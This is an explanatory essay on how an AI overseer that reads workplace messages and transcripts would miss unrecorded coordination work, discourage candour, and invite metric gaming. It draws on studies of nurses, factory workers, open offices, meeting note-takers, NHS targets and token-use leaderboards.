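| Average times volunteering in ten rounds, mixed groups | 3.4 | 2.3 |
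| Average times volunteering in ten rounds, single-sex groups | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Chance of being asked, mixed groups | 39% | 27% |
| Volunteered when asked | 76% | 51% |
| Volunteered when somebody else was asked | 14% | 14% |

A fourth experiment gave only weak support to the explanation from beliefs. Outsiders predicted who had volunteered in an earlier session, and they expected women to volunteer more often by only about 2 percentage points, when the real gap was 11. The researchers point out that the scoring rule encouraged cautious answers, and that a small difference in expectations could still tip a group toward one outcome. The participants were also mostly 18- and 19-year-olds clicking a button for small sums. The university data are more realistic but come from a single institution.

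An AI overseer could help here by keeping a tally of who does these tasks, which few managers do. A manager who knew that the same two women had taken the notes at 40 of the last 50 meetings could start a rota. But the overseer would have to treat the notes as work that somebody did, and not merely as a source of information about everyone else in the meeting. An AI system that assigned these tasks to whoever had accepted them most readily in the past would keep giving them to the same people, and would probably send more of them to women.

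### The nurses who listed their work

Nurses tried the remedy people often suggest to Ruth and wrote down their unseen work, and they had good reason to. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, quotes a standard textbook on medical records explaining that some hospitals removed the nurses' notes from a patient's file after discharge, stored them somewhere less accessible, and destroyed them once the legal time limit had passed. Hospital accounts often included nursing in the price of the room. When nurses filled in for physiotherapists at weekends, their department did not always receive the money.

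Nurses caused some of the gaps themselves. A complaint from 1917 describes the nurse who stands up at every convention to ask whether she should neglect her patients to write about them. Decades later, few nurses wrote the care plans that accreditation required.

In the early 1990s, researchers in Iowa published the Nursing Interventions Classification. Its original version listed 336 things nurses do, including cough enhancement and humour, each with a name, a definition, a set of activities and background reading. Hospitals could use the list to compare nursing between wards and study its results, and accountants could see the nursing work that had been hidden in the room price.

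The list also came to cover coordination. *Nurses' use and delegation of indirect care interventions* (1996) reports a survey of 171 nurses about 26 tasks that nurses do as managers of the care environment. The nurses said they would not delegate most of these tasks, and the second edition of the classification included them.

Once a hospital has a list of tasks, however, it can ask which ones need a nurse. Bowker and colleagues warn that managers could use the classification to break the job up and give the "unskilled" parts to other staff. A nurse who straightens a patient's bedclothes may also be noticing that he is short of breath. If an assistant straightens them instead, his shortness of breath may go unnoticed.

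The designers knew this, so they defined each intervention but left the smaller steps within it vague, to let nurses keep some discretion and to stop managers from timing every movement. Bowker and colleagues admire the compromise but don't claim to know how it turned out, and they call the drawbacks of visibility "as yet uncertain". The case shows clearly why a profession would want its work to be counted and also want to avoid that, but it doesn't measure how much recognition nurses gained or how much control they lost.

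Nurses at one of the four test sites had more immediate complaints. They said that learning the system was like going to a different foreign country every day and that it turned experts into novices. The project team suspected that some nurses picked whatever options the screen showed instead of searching for the right one. A language model can read notes in the nurses' own words, so they would not have these problems.

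But it would also undo the designers' compromise. The vagueness protected nurses partly because no manager had time to read thousands of notes and count the small steps, but a language model can do this. Staff whose everyday messages go to an AI overseer also can't choose how much detail to reveal, as the Iowa team could when publishing about nursing.

Bowker and colleagues also point out that it is hard to show that any system of records has overlooked something, because a critic needs evidence of the missing work and the system only keeps evidence of the work it covers. When the classification's supporters said that it would lose nothing vital, nobody could easily prove them wrong.

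### Finding helpers from message patterns

Coordination leaves some traces even when nobody describes it. People who rely on Ruth message her to ask if she has five minutes, invite her to meetings outside her own team, and answer her quickly. Software can use these contacts to map who works with whom, and the map may link people who are far apart on the organization chart.

The most encouraging result comes from *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (Eagle, Pentland and Lazer, 2009), which studied 94 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their phones logged calls and detected which other participants were nearby. The researchers compared these logs with what people said about their relationships, and could identify 95 percent of friendships from the logs alone. Much of the signal came from who spent evenings and weekends together off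 campus. An employer's message archive has no comparable data, and friends are not always the people one relies on at work.

Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, made a similar comparison using email inside a company. They tried to predict which contacts employees would name as significant from the number of messages, whether both sides wrote, and how fast people replied. Each method predicted this partly, and none was much better than the others. People also email many colleagues they would never name, so software has to find a few important contacts among many routine ones.

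That makes false alarms a serious problem. Take a company of 100 people, which has 4,950 possible pairs, and suppose that in 250 of them one person really depends on the other. Software that finds 95 percent of those pairs, and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the rest, will produce this list:

0.95 × 250 ≈ 238 correct pairs

0.05 × 4,700 = 235 wrong pairs

Half the list is wrong, although the software is right about 95 percent of all pairs. (The numbers are invented, but important pairs are a small minority in any large company.)

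When message records disagree with what people say about their contacts, the people may be wrong. Bernard, Killworth and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (1984) and concluded that about half of what people report about their own contacts is probably incorrect in some way. The errors follow a pattern. In *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy* (1987), Freeman, Romney and Freeman asked people to recall who had attended a particular seminar. People tended to name regulars who had missed it and forget occasional visitors who had come. Memory is therefore a poor guide to one week's contacts but a better guide to lasting relationships. A firm that wants to know whom its billing team usually turns to can reasonably ask the team.

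All these studies are older than current language models, which improve on counting messages because they can also read them. Ten messages from Ruth might be help, nagging or a quarrel, and a model can usually distinguish these. In the test by Li and colleagues, the best agents matched or beat people at inferring behaviour from scattered messages, but the test did not cover whom people relied on. People who sit together may also message each other less, so the map could show some of the closest working relationships as weak.

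A company could ignore contacts and look at results, as Weidmann and Deming did, to see whether teams do better after Ruth joins. It would need many teams with comparable results, but Ruth may join only two in five years. Managers also tend to send someone like Ruth to projects that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison could suggest that projects go wrong when she arrives. The method is more likely to work on a hospital ward or in a call centre, where rotating shifts put the same people together in many combinations for reasons that have little to do with how the work is going.

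## What people stop saying and trying when they are recorded

The gaps described so far would exist even if nobody at Ruth's company knew about the AI overseer. Once people know about it, they also start choosing what to say in front of it.

Suppose Ruth suspects that the plan for a new billing system won't work, but can't yet say why. In an unrecorded meeting, she can raise the doubt, hear why she is wrong, and let everyone forget it. If there is a transcript, the remark will still be there months later, without her tone of voice, and the overseer may treat it as a bad prediction or as resistance to the plan. Her doubt is just as useful to the team, but voicing it is now riskier for her. Recording also makes it riskier to admit a mistake, suggest a half-formed idea or describe a shortcut that breaks a rule, but not to give a tidy status update.

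Ruth may keep the doubt to herself, so no one else at the company learns of it. Or she may mention it to a colleague on the way to lunch, and then someone else at the company knows about it but the overseer has no record of it.

The written record can therefore grow while becoming less representative. Suppose a team makes 100 remarks about a project each week, of which 20 are risky ones such as doubts and admitted mistakes:

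| | Routine remarks | Risky remarks | Total | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the team says | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| What reaches the record before meetings have transcripts | 30 | 6 | 36 | 17% |
| What reaches the record afterwards | 70 | 3 | 73 | 4% |

In this invented example, transcripts raise overall coverage of what the team says from 36 to 73 percent, but coverage of risky remarks falls from 30 to 15 percent. Someone reading the record would think the team had almost no doubts.

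### What the factory workers hid

The best evidence that people hide useful behaviour comes from a factory in southern China, described in *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012). It employed 14,000 people and was then the second-largest mobile phone factory in the world. Its managers had made the work as visible as they could. They could see across each floor, hat colours showed everyone's role, and a whiteboard at the end of each line showed its hourly output.

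Ethan Bernstein, of Harvard Business School, placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers. Only three senior managers knew who they were. The students' coworkers taught them quick ways to do each task, and also to switch to the official method whenever a manager or customer came into view.

One task was putting barcode labels on small metal covers. Under the official method, a worker peeled off a label, fitted a cover to a circuit board and did this for each board, then took every board back out of its rack to scan it. Workers preferred to scan the labels while they were still lined up on the roll, and then stick them on with one hand. One student thought this was at least four times as fast. Her trainer used the official method when a supervisor was hovering and the line was quiet, and went back to the faster one when work piled up.

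The workers also hid articulation work, in this case helping wherever the line was falling behind. The rules allowed one person at each station, but a student counted 17 people at 13 stations. When an important visitor came, a colleague led the extra workers to a rest area until the visitor had gone.

The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so working faster didn't earn them more. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and workers told the students that explaining a better method to management took too much effort. A training coordinator who had worked her way up from the line said that people always asked how much an idea was worth, and workers didn't have the data to answer.

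Line leaders knew about the shortcuts. One said the best of them kept "one eye closed and one eye open." A human supervisor can choose to overlook a useful breach of the rules, but an AI overseer that reports everything it finds can't, unless someone designs it to make exceptions.

### The curtain experiment

Bernstein returned ten months later, planning to test the effect of making the work more visible. The factory's engineers had hung a curtain between two lines to keep the comparison valid. A worker told one of his new student observers that the line would be much more productive with curtains all the way around it, and Bernstein tested her idea instead.

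He picked two of the 16 lines at random and surrounded them with curtains for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so four groups worked behind curtains and 28 worked in the open. The factory still counted every device electronically, so the curtains hid how people worked but not how much they produced.

Behind the curtains, output rose from 216.0 to 240.0 defect-free units an hour. On the open lines it slipped from 219.1 to 218.2. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

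(240.0 − 216.0) − (218.2 − 219.1) = 24.9 units an hour

That is a gain of about 12 percent. Bernstein describes the improvement as up to 10 to 15 percent, though his estimates that allow for lasting differences between lines go as low as 14.5 units, or about 7 percent. Four groups is also a very small sample. His most cautious calculation reduces each group's results to one figure before the curtains and one after. It gives a gain of 21 units with a standard error of nearly 10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 40 units.

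The night shift's output rose from 212 to 247 even though its workers thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. This makes it less likely that they worked harder just because researchers were paying attention to them, as people sometimes do.

The workers credited the gain about equally to being able to fix small problems at once, try new methods, and work without interruptions or the need to hide. They tried 16 innovations in the first week. On one line, an assistant supervisor asked everyone to copy down the English error messages they couldn't read, got an engineering manager to translate them, and posted the translations beside the computers. Until then, workers had stopped and waited for an engineer even when the message only meant "please try again".

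The new methods became known after about a month, when the factory's analysts noticed the higher output and people came inside the curtains to see what had changed. By then the workers had the data that managers had always asked for.

### From the factory to the office

Bernstein lists several limits of his study. It covered one company, and the curtains gave privacy to groups, not individuals. He cites another study in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when a faster colleague could see them. He also could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell, because the busy season came first, and by the time it ended most of the lines were due to close.

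Offices differ from this factory in ways that could make privacy more or less useful. The factory counted good devices, so it could tell that the hidden shortcuts were helping. Few offices have such a count, and an engineer who skips a security review may also consider that a useful shortcut. An AI overseer doesn't wander over to chat or pick up the parts, so part of the curtains' benefit wouldn't apply. But the factory workers could change methods for ten minutes when they saw a manager coming. Office staff get no such warning from an AI overseer, so they would have to use the official method all the time or do the work somewhere it can't read.

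*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a similar result from a more recent experiment, in which workers categorized images on a computer with the help of AI recommendations. Some knew that human resources specialists would see how much they relied on the AI. Those workers relied on it less and got more answers wrong, even though the specialists could also see their accuracy. Like the workers who peeled labels one at a time when a supervisor was near, they gave up an effective method because of how it would look. The effect lasted through all 50 rounds, though that is a short time compared with a job.

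### When the office walls come down

Exposure can also lead people to write to each other instead of talking. Bernstein and Turban (2018), in *The impact of the ‘open’ workspace on human collaboration*, followed two large companies that replaced the cubicles at their headquarters with open floors, hoping that people would talk more. Volunteers wore badges that registered a conversation when two people faced each other within ten metres and took turns to speak, but didn't record the words. The researchers also counted emails from the companies' servers and, at the first company, instant messages.

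At the first company, 52 people went from 5.8 hours of face-to-face contact a day to 1.7, a fall of 72 percent. They sent each other 56 percent more emails and 67 percent more instant messages. At the second, face-to-face contact among 100 people fell by roughly 70 percent, while email between them rose by 22 to 50 percent, depending on how it was calculated.

An AI overseer that could read only the first company's messages would have reported that collaboration was up by more than half. The increase was about four emails and seven instant messages per person per day, which can't have replaced four hours of conversation. Executives there told the researchers that, by the company's own measures, productivity had fallen. Bernstein and Turban also found that changes in who talked to whom did not predict changes in who emailed whom, and they warned researchers against using email as a stand-in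 for conversation.

Everyone in each study moved at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and other changes at the companies could explain some of the drop. People may also have stopped talking to avoid disturbing their neighbours rather than because they felt watched.

Talking was less private than email on the open floor, so people moved to text. When an overseer reads messages and transcripts, an unrecorded conversation is more private, so the same motive would move people away from text, though neither company tested this.

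### Monitoring by software and by people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of many studies of electronic monitoring at work. This early version of the analysis concluded that workers have more positive attitudes when employers monitor openly and less invasively. The final version, published in 2022, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, and found that it raises stress whatever form it takes. Monitoring may still help in some jobs and hurt in others, with the gains and losses averaging out to an effect near zero. But the result puts the burden of proof on firms that expect better work simply from watching people more closely.

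Experiments have since compared AI with human observers. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 157 students to think up ideas for a theme park over Zoom. A research assistant watched some groups. Others saw a participant called "AI Technology Feed", which was really an account the researchers had set up. Three minutes in, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes. Those under the supposed AI averaged 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for those under a person. They were also more likely to criticize the monitoring afterwards (31 percent against 7 percent).

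In that experiment the assistant came and went while the AI account stayed, so Schlund and Zitek ran another with 117 students in which both stayed throughout and sent the same written message. The gap narrowed to 6.2 ideas under the AI versus 7.7 under the assistant. Students under the AI felt less free, which seemed to explain why they complained more but not why they had fewer ideas. Neither experiment included unmonitored students, so the results can't show how much monitoring itself reduces the number of ideas.

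The purpose of the monitoring also affected how people expected to react. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine a call-centre job in which either software or a person analysed some of their calls. When the analysis would be used to evaluate them, people expected to feel less free under software than under a person. When it was meant to help them improve, there was no significant difference, and fewer people in both groups thought about quitting than when they were being evaluated. The job was imaginary, though, and staff who are told that monitoring is for their development may change their minds once the same data is used in a pay review.

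People may also produce more text when they expect an AI to read it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images each, with bonuses for the best 30 percent. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the others that a graduate would.

| | Human judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
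| Average time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10% | 20% |
| Score from human graders (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Score from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |

Human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT preferred those written for a person. After adjusting for length, both preferred the captions written for a person. But the judge people were writing for affected how long their captions were, so the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. It is safer to conclude that people wrote more in less time for an AI than that they wrote worse.

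People who are recorded may also change what they reveal. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that candidates present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they think it values that. An employee with the same belief might withhold from an AI a hunch she would have told her manager.

However, in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), AI managers scored people more harshly than human managers did and paid them 40 percent less without reducing their motivation. The paper warns that workers will resist systems that go far enough to feel coercive. Motivation also differs from candour, since someone can keep working hard after she has stopped mentioning problems.

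### AI note-takers in meetings

AI note-takers transcribe calls and send round summaries, so remarks that would once have gone unrecorded are now written down. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes note-takers that stay on a call after some people have left, transcribe the gossip, and email it to the whole team. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an American case in which a note-taker circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made after a participant had left. According to beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times article, transcripts keep jokes and slips that the speaker corrected at once, and the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see the transcripts.

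So people have good reasons to be careful. Some of the resulting silence is good, since colleagues are better off when people are afraid to make discriminatory remarks about them.

It is less clear how much a meeting loses when people speak carefully. Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?* reports that leaders worry most about a loss of candour, including less willingness to challenge ideas, but this is opinion from people who advise executives. *AutoMeet* (2025) reports a small survey in automotive engineering, in which most of the 41 people who answered would let software record their meetings to produce minutes. Asked for reasons against, 12 mentioned confidential information and only four said that recording inhibits open discussion or creative ideas. However, they were asked about a recording that would be deleted after processing and used for nothing else. An AI overseer that kept transcripts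 for the annual review would meet neither condition.

Recording might also help people who usually struggle to be heard. Rebecca Hinds, a researcher on organizations, worked with the note-taking company Read AI on data from 159,870 meetings. In Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work*, she writes that women spoke about 9 percent more than their share of participants would predict. Read AI reports that managers spoke only about 3 percent more than other staff, after adjusting for the size of each group, and attributes this to talking time being visible. But all the meetings were recorded, and Hinds says nobody can tell whether the AI caused the pattern. Talking time also doesn't show whether anyone disagreed.

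For a fair test, researchers would switch the note-taker on in randomly chosen meetings. But they couldn't transcribe the other meetings for comparison without recording them too. They would have to ask participants afterwards whether they had held anything back, or use observers whom the group treats as members, as Bernstein did.

*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) tested an AI agent that privately asked people for feedback after each meeting and passed it on before the next one. In a laboratory study of 28 people, speaking time became more balanced. Ten people at a small consulting firm used the agent mostly to reflect on their own behaviour, because the firm's circumstances made it hard to exchange feedback. The paper also cites earlier work in which participants liked talking to an AI agent and told it about their frustrations.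 So people don't always hold back around software, and some may tell it things they wouldn't say to a colleague.

### Will the record drift away from the company?

Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, thinks people will keep talking in private whatever the company wants. She makes this argument in *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟* (O'Connor, 2026), an Arabic translation of a November column that The Irish Times also carried. She accepts that a searchable store of everything a company knows could be very useful, especially to new staff, since memories fade and key people leave. But she suspects that many employees will dislike working this way. If private conversations continue, she argues, the gap between them and the record will widen, and the AI agents' picture of the organization will become inaccurate in subtle ways that could cause trouble.

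O'Connor cites Bernstein's research and gives an example from her own work. Financial Times journalists can write directly in the publishing system, where editors and colleagues can see an article taking shape, but she always writes on her own device and pastes in the finished draft. The system then has an accurate copy of the article but no record of the openings she threw away.

O'Connor's example explains why a gap would exist, but not why it would widen. If the same share of doubts stayed private every year, the record would be incomplete but no worse than before. The gap would widen if people learned from what happened to others, for instance if someone lost a raise over a remark in a transcript and the rest of the team went quiet. It would also widen if teams kept changing recorded plans in private, because the outdated plans would pile up. Both seem likely in a company that rates people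 from the record, but she gives no measurements of either.

Some errors in the record get noticed because they cause visible problems. An Anthropic employee reportedly kept getting requests for Claude T-shirts and mugs from AI agents that had read an outdated document, which made the mistake obvious. When nobody records a doubt, nothing similar reveals the omission, and the overseer keeps reporting that the team is confident.

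### Does open work teach people?

Lütke's apprenticeship argument for keeping Shopify's agent in open channels points the opposite way. O'Connor reports that Lütke compares the result to a training workshop that needs no curriculum, training plan or manager, only work that is as visible as possible. Research supports part of this. *Making Transparency Transparent*, a later review by Bernstein, lists studies in which making activity visible motivated people, spread knowledge and helped them learn.

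The curtain experiment also supports part of that claim. Inside the curtains, workers could see more of what their colleagues were doing than before, because nobody was hiding it. They taught themselves the neighbouring stations and asked for a large screen showing their true output. The curtained area was a training workshop too, but managers mostly stayed out of it. At Shopify, a new hire's basic question is visible to her teammates, who can learn from the answer, and also to her manager and the chief executive.

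Shopify's published figures can't show whether this puts people off, because they count what employees asked the agent, not what they decided against asking. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers used AI less when personnel staff could see it. But in a company whose chief executive uses the agent in public, people may feel pressure to use it even when their own judgement is better.

A company could test the two views by randomly giving half its teams an agent that works in company-wide channels and the other half one that works in channels only the team can read. After six months the teams would swap, giving the reversal that Bernstein never got. The company would have to measure the results outside the channels, for example by timing new hires on a standard task done alone, counting the faults each team catches before customers do, and asking staff anonymously how often they had held back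 a question or a doubt.

If Lütke is right, new hires on the open teams should improve faster and pick up skills that nobody on their own team has. If hiding matters more, people on the open teams should hold back more and try fewer new methods, and both effects should reverse after the swap. Juniors could easily learn faster in the open while experienced staff experiment less, and the company would then have to decide whether it needs faster learning or more experimentation.

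Such a test needs a lot of teams. A common rule of thumb for having an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect is:

teams in each group ≈ 16 × (spread between teams ÷ size of effect)²

If the standard deviation between teams is 20 percent and the company wants to detect a 10 percent difference, it needs about 16 × 2² = 64 teams in each group. Comparing each team with itself after the swap would reduce that number. A company the size of Shopify could run the test, but one with ten teams probably wouldn't learn much from it.

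## How people shape the record to score well

Staff who know that an AI overseer will rate them can keep quiet, but they can also spend their time on work that shows up best in the written record, describe their work more flatteringly, or record work they never did.

An AI overseer's rating is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what an organization wants but cannot measure directly. Goodhart's law describes what happens to a proxy when people have a reason to raise it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, gives the best-known version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern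 and is a little too strong, because some measures stay useful for years after people start aiming at them. The damage depends on what people can do to raise the measure.

### Rewarding the recorded half of a job

Rewarding an accurate measure can do harm even if nobody cheats. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using examples such as a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers then spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

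A simple version of their model fits Ruth. She chooses an amount of recorded effort, *a*, and an amount of unrecorded effort, *b*, to make this total as large as possible:

wa + mb − ½(a² + b²) − gab

Here *w* is the reward she expects for each unit of recorded effort, and *m* is her own motive for the rest, such as liking the new hire or hating waste. The third term is the strain of working, which grows faster the more she does. The last term makes each kind of work more tiring when she is already doing a lot of the other, and *g* sets the strength of this effect. If *g* is 0, there is no such effect, and if it is close to 1, the two kinds of work draw on almost the same time and energy.

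Ruth stops adding effort of either kind when the next unit costs her as much as it brings:

w = a + gb

m = b + ga

Solving the two equations together gives:

a = (w − gm) / (1 − g²)

b = (m − gw) / (1 − g²)

If a formula gives a negative amount, Ruth does none of that work. The reward for recorded effort has a minus sign in the formula for *b*, so paying her more for closing tickets makes her help people less, even though nothing about helping has changed.

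Suppose g = 0.5 and m = 1, and a unit of unrecorded effort is worth three times as much to the company as a unit of recorded effort, so that value is a + 3b:

| Reward for recorded effort (w) | Recorded effort (a) | Unrecorded effort (b) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Doubling the reward triples Ruth's recorded effort, ends her unrecorded effort and cuts her value to the company by a quarter. An AI overseer that can read only the recorded part would report that her output had tripled, and every ticket it counted would be real. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary than to pay for the measurable part of the job, even when it can measure that part well.

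The result reverses when the two kinds of work compete less. Each unit added to the reward *w* raises recorded effort by 1/(1 − *g*²) and lowers unrecorded effort by *g*/(1 − *g*²). Since unrecorded effort is worth three times as much, the company gains when *g* is below 1/3. At *g* = 0.2, for example, doubling the reward raises value from 3.33 to 3.75. If *g* is negative, the two kinds of work help each other, and a higher reward increases both. This could happen if writing a design note shows Ruth whom she needs to talk to. Automatic transcription could lower *g*, because it records some of Ruth's help without taking her time.

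A company also loses nothing if *m* is zero, because Ruth would do no unrecorded work at any level of *w*. Firms that have relied heavily on goodwill have the most to lose. Once unrecorded effort has fallen to zero, raising *w* further increases value, because there is no unrecorded effort left to crowd out. Value returns to 2.67 when *w* reaches 2.67. If the reward is money, the company is by then paying Ruth 7.1 for recorded effort instead of 0.67.

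These numbers are invented, and the model treats Ruth's own motive as fixed. In practice, she might care less about helping if her rating ignores that help, or more if a colleague is grateful.

### Shifting, relabelling and fabricating

In the model, Ruth responds by *shifting effort* from work that doesn't count to work that does. The record remains true, so even a better reader would find nothing wrong with it.

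She could also leave her work as it is and change how the record describes it. This *relabelling* can make the record more accurate or less. If she opens a ticket each time she helps somebody, the record includes work the overseer used to miss. If she splits one bug fix into four tickets, the record shows more work than she did. Software that counts tickets would credit her with all four, but a language model that reads them might detect that they describe a single fix.

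*Fabrication* means recording work that nobody did or nobody needed. Ruth might write up a mentoring session that never took place. If the notes are plausible, an overseer can catch her only by comparing them with something else, such as the other person's calendar.

### Targets in English hospitals

All three responses turned up in the English health service, where the stakes were high and outsiders checked some of the data. From 2001 to 2005 the government published yearly ratings of zero to three stars for trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, call this a process of naming and shaming. The stars depended on a few key targets, many of them about waiting times. Twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

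A longer paper, Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), describes substantial improvements. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did, even though more people were coming in, and auditors found that patients were more satisfied. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but many fell far short until the target counted towards their star ratings. The longest waits for planned operations also fell sharply in England, but not in the other countries of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings.

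Some of this harmed patients whom no target covered. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which nobody was measuring. Staff there found that 25 patients had lost their sight over two years because of the delays, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. This is an example of the multitask model. The hospital did see its new patients sooner, and its figures for them could have been accurate.

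Other trusts relabelled emergency calls. The share that ambulance services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, more than differences in how ill people were could plausibly explain. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when the patient came through the door. Some trusts also falsified their records. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, and auditors found that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

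Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. They compare the target system with Soviet planning, which also did well at first. But emergency departments did see patients sooner, and those patients would have waited longer if the government had refused to set targets for fear of gaming.

Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, draws on interviews with senior British officials and finds the same three kinds of gaming that economists had described in the Soviet Union. Managers may distort what they produce, see no point in doing better than the target, or hold back this year because a good result would raise next year's target. Economists call the last of these the *ratchet effect*. An AI overseer that compares employees with their own records from last year would create this effect for every employee.

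### Amazon's ranking of AI use

Hospital managers had to alter records by hand. At Amazon in 2026, software developers could raise their scores by leaving a program running.

AI systems process text in small pieces called *tokens*, and companies can count how many each employee uses. Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. A leaderboard called Kirorank ranked people by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI tool for writing software. Some had AI agents carry out pointless tasks to climb the leaderboard, a practice known as *tokenmaxxing*. Amazon closed it in May. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that the leaderboard had been introduced with "good intentions" but had led to extra costs.

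Sources disagree about who created the ranking. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) attributes it to Amazon, but heise online reports that employees created it. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was a trial dashboard, not an approved tool. If so, people were fabricating work to do well on a list with no official standing.

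Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Roytburg reports that several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. In the model, *w* is the reward Ruth expects, regardless of the official policy. So even if a company promises to use its AI overseer only for coordination, staff may write for the overseer as though their pay depended on it.

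Something similar happened at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The dashboard came down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that this was the employee's decision. Much of the use may have been productive. Meta's chief technology officer said his best engineer was spending as much as his own salary on tokens and getting five to ten times as much done. But a ranking by token use doesn't show the difference between that engineer and someone whose agent rewrote the same file all night.

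In October, Amazon published a memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz calls measures such as token use and numbers of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. He says Amazon uses them because the results it really cares about take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. But he also says that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that engineers and managers may use them with care when thinking about careers and performance. The memo gives no figures for the correlation, and Tilo points out that it doesn't say whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions.

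Both of Terkowitz's claims could be true for now. Imagine a firm with 100 strong developers and 100 weak ones, where 80 of the strong and 20 of the weak use AI heavily. Heavy use is then a useful sign of skill, because 80 percent of heavy users are strong. If the firm starts rewarding heavy use, and another 60 weak developers run agents that do no useful work, 80 of the 160 heavy users will be strong. A heavy user will then be no more likely to be strong than a developer picked at random. A correlation measured before the reward is therefore weak evidence of the correlation afterwards.

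The memo offers some protection against this. It advises managers to check whether their heaviest AI users are delivering more, and to learn why their lightest users use it so little. Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document the reasons, which the memo calls "a finding, not a failing." Instead of counting tokens, another measure Amazon has adopted tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to fake, but someone has to decide which code is useful.

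Other employers may be repeating the mistake. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, 87 percent of whom had already changed how they evaluate staff. Of those, 75 percent now reward how often someone uses AI, while 63 percent give more weight to critical thinking. monday.com, which sponsored the survey, sells work-tracking software and recommends making work more traceable, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

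Inflated output also uses up colleagues' time. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Shopify's Tobi Lütke complained about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that other people have to sort out. Each one adds to the sender's record, but a colleague who spends an hour working out that the code is useless may leave no record of that work.

### When writing no longer shows effort

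Text is also easy to produce now, and many office workers produce little else. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, observed in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that organizations treat the number of words as a sign of effort, their quality as a sign of intelligence, and the absence of errors as a sign of care. An employee with an AI assistant can now produce a report with all three signs in a few minutes.

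Economists use the theory of *signalling*, which Michael Spence set out in 1973, to explain why such signs ever worked. A signal is informative if capable people can produce it more easily than others. Suppose a good programmer can write a well-aimed application letter in 10 minutes, a poor one needs 40, and either would spend up to 20 minutes for a chance at the job. Only the good programmer writes one, so the employer can learn something from it even if the letter is dull. If AI cuts the time to one minute for both, both send excellent letters and the employer can't use them to tell the two apart.

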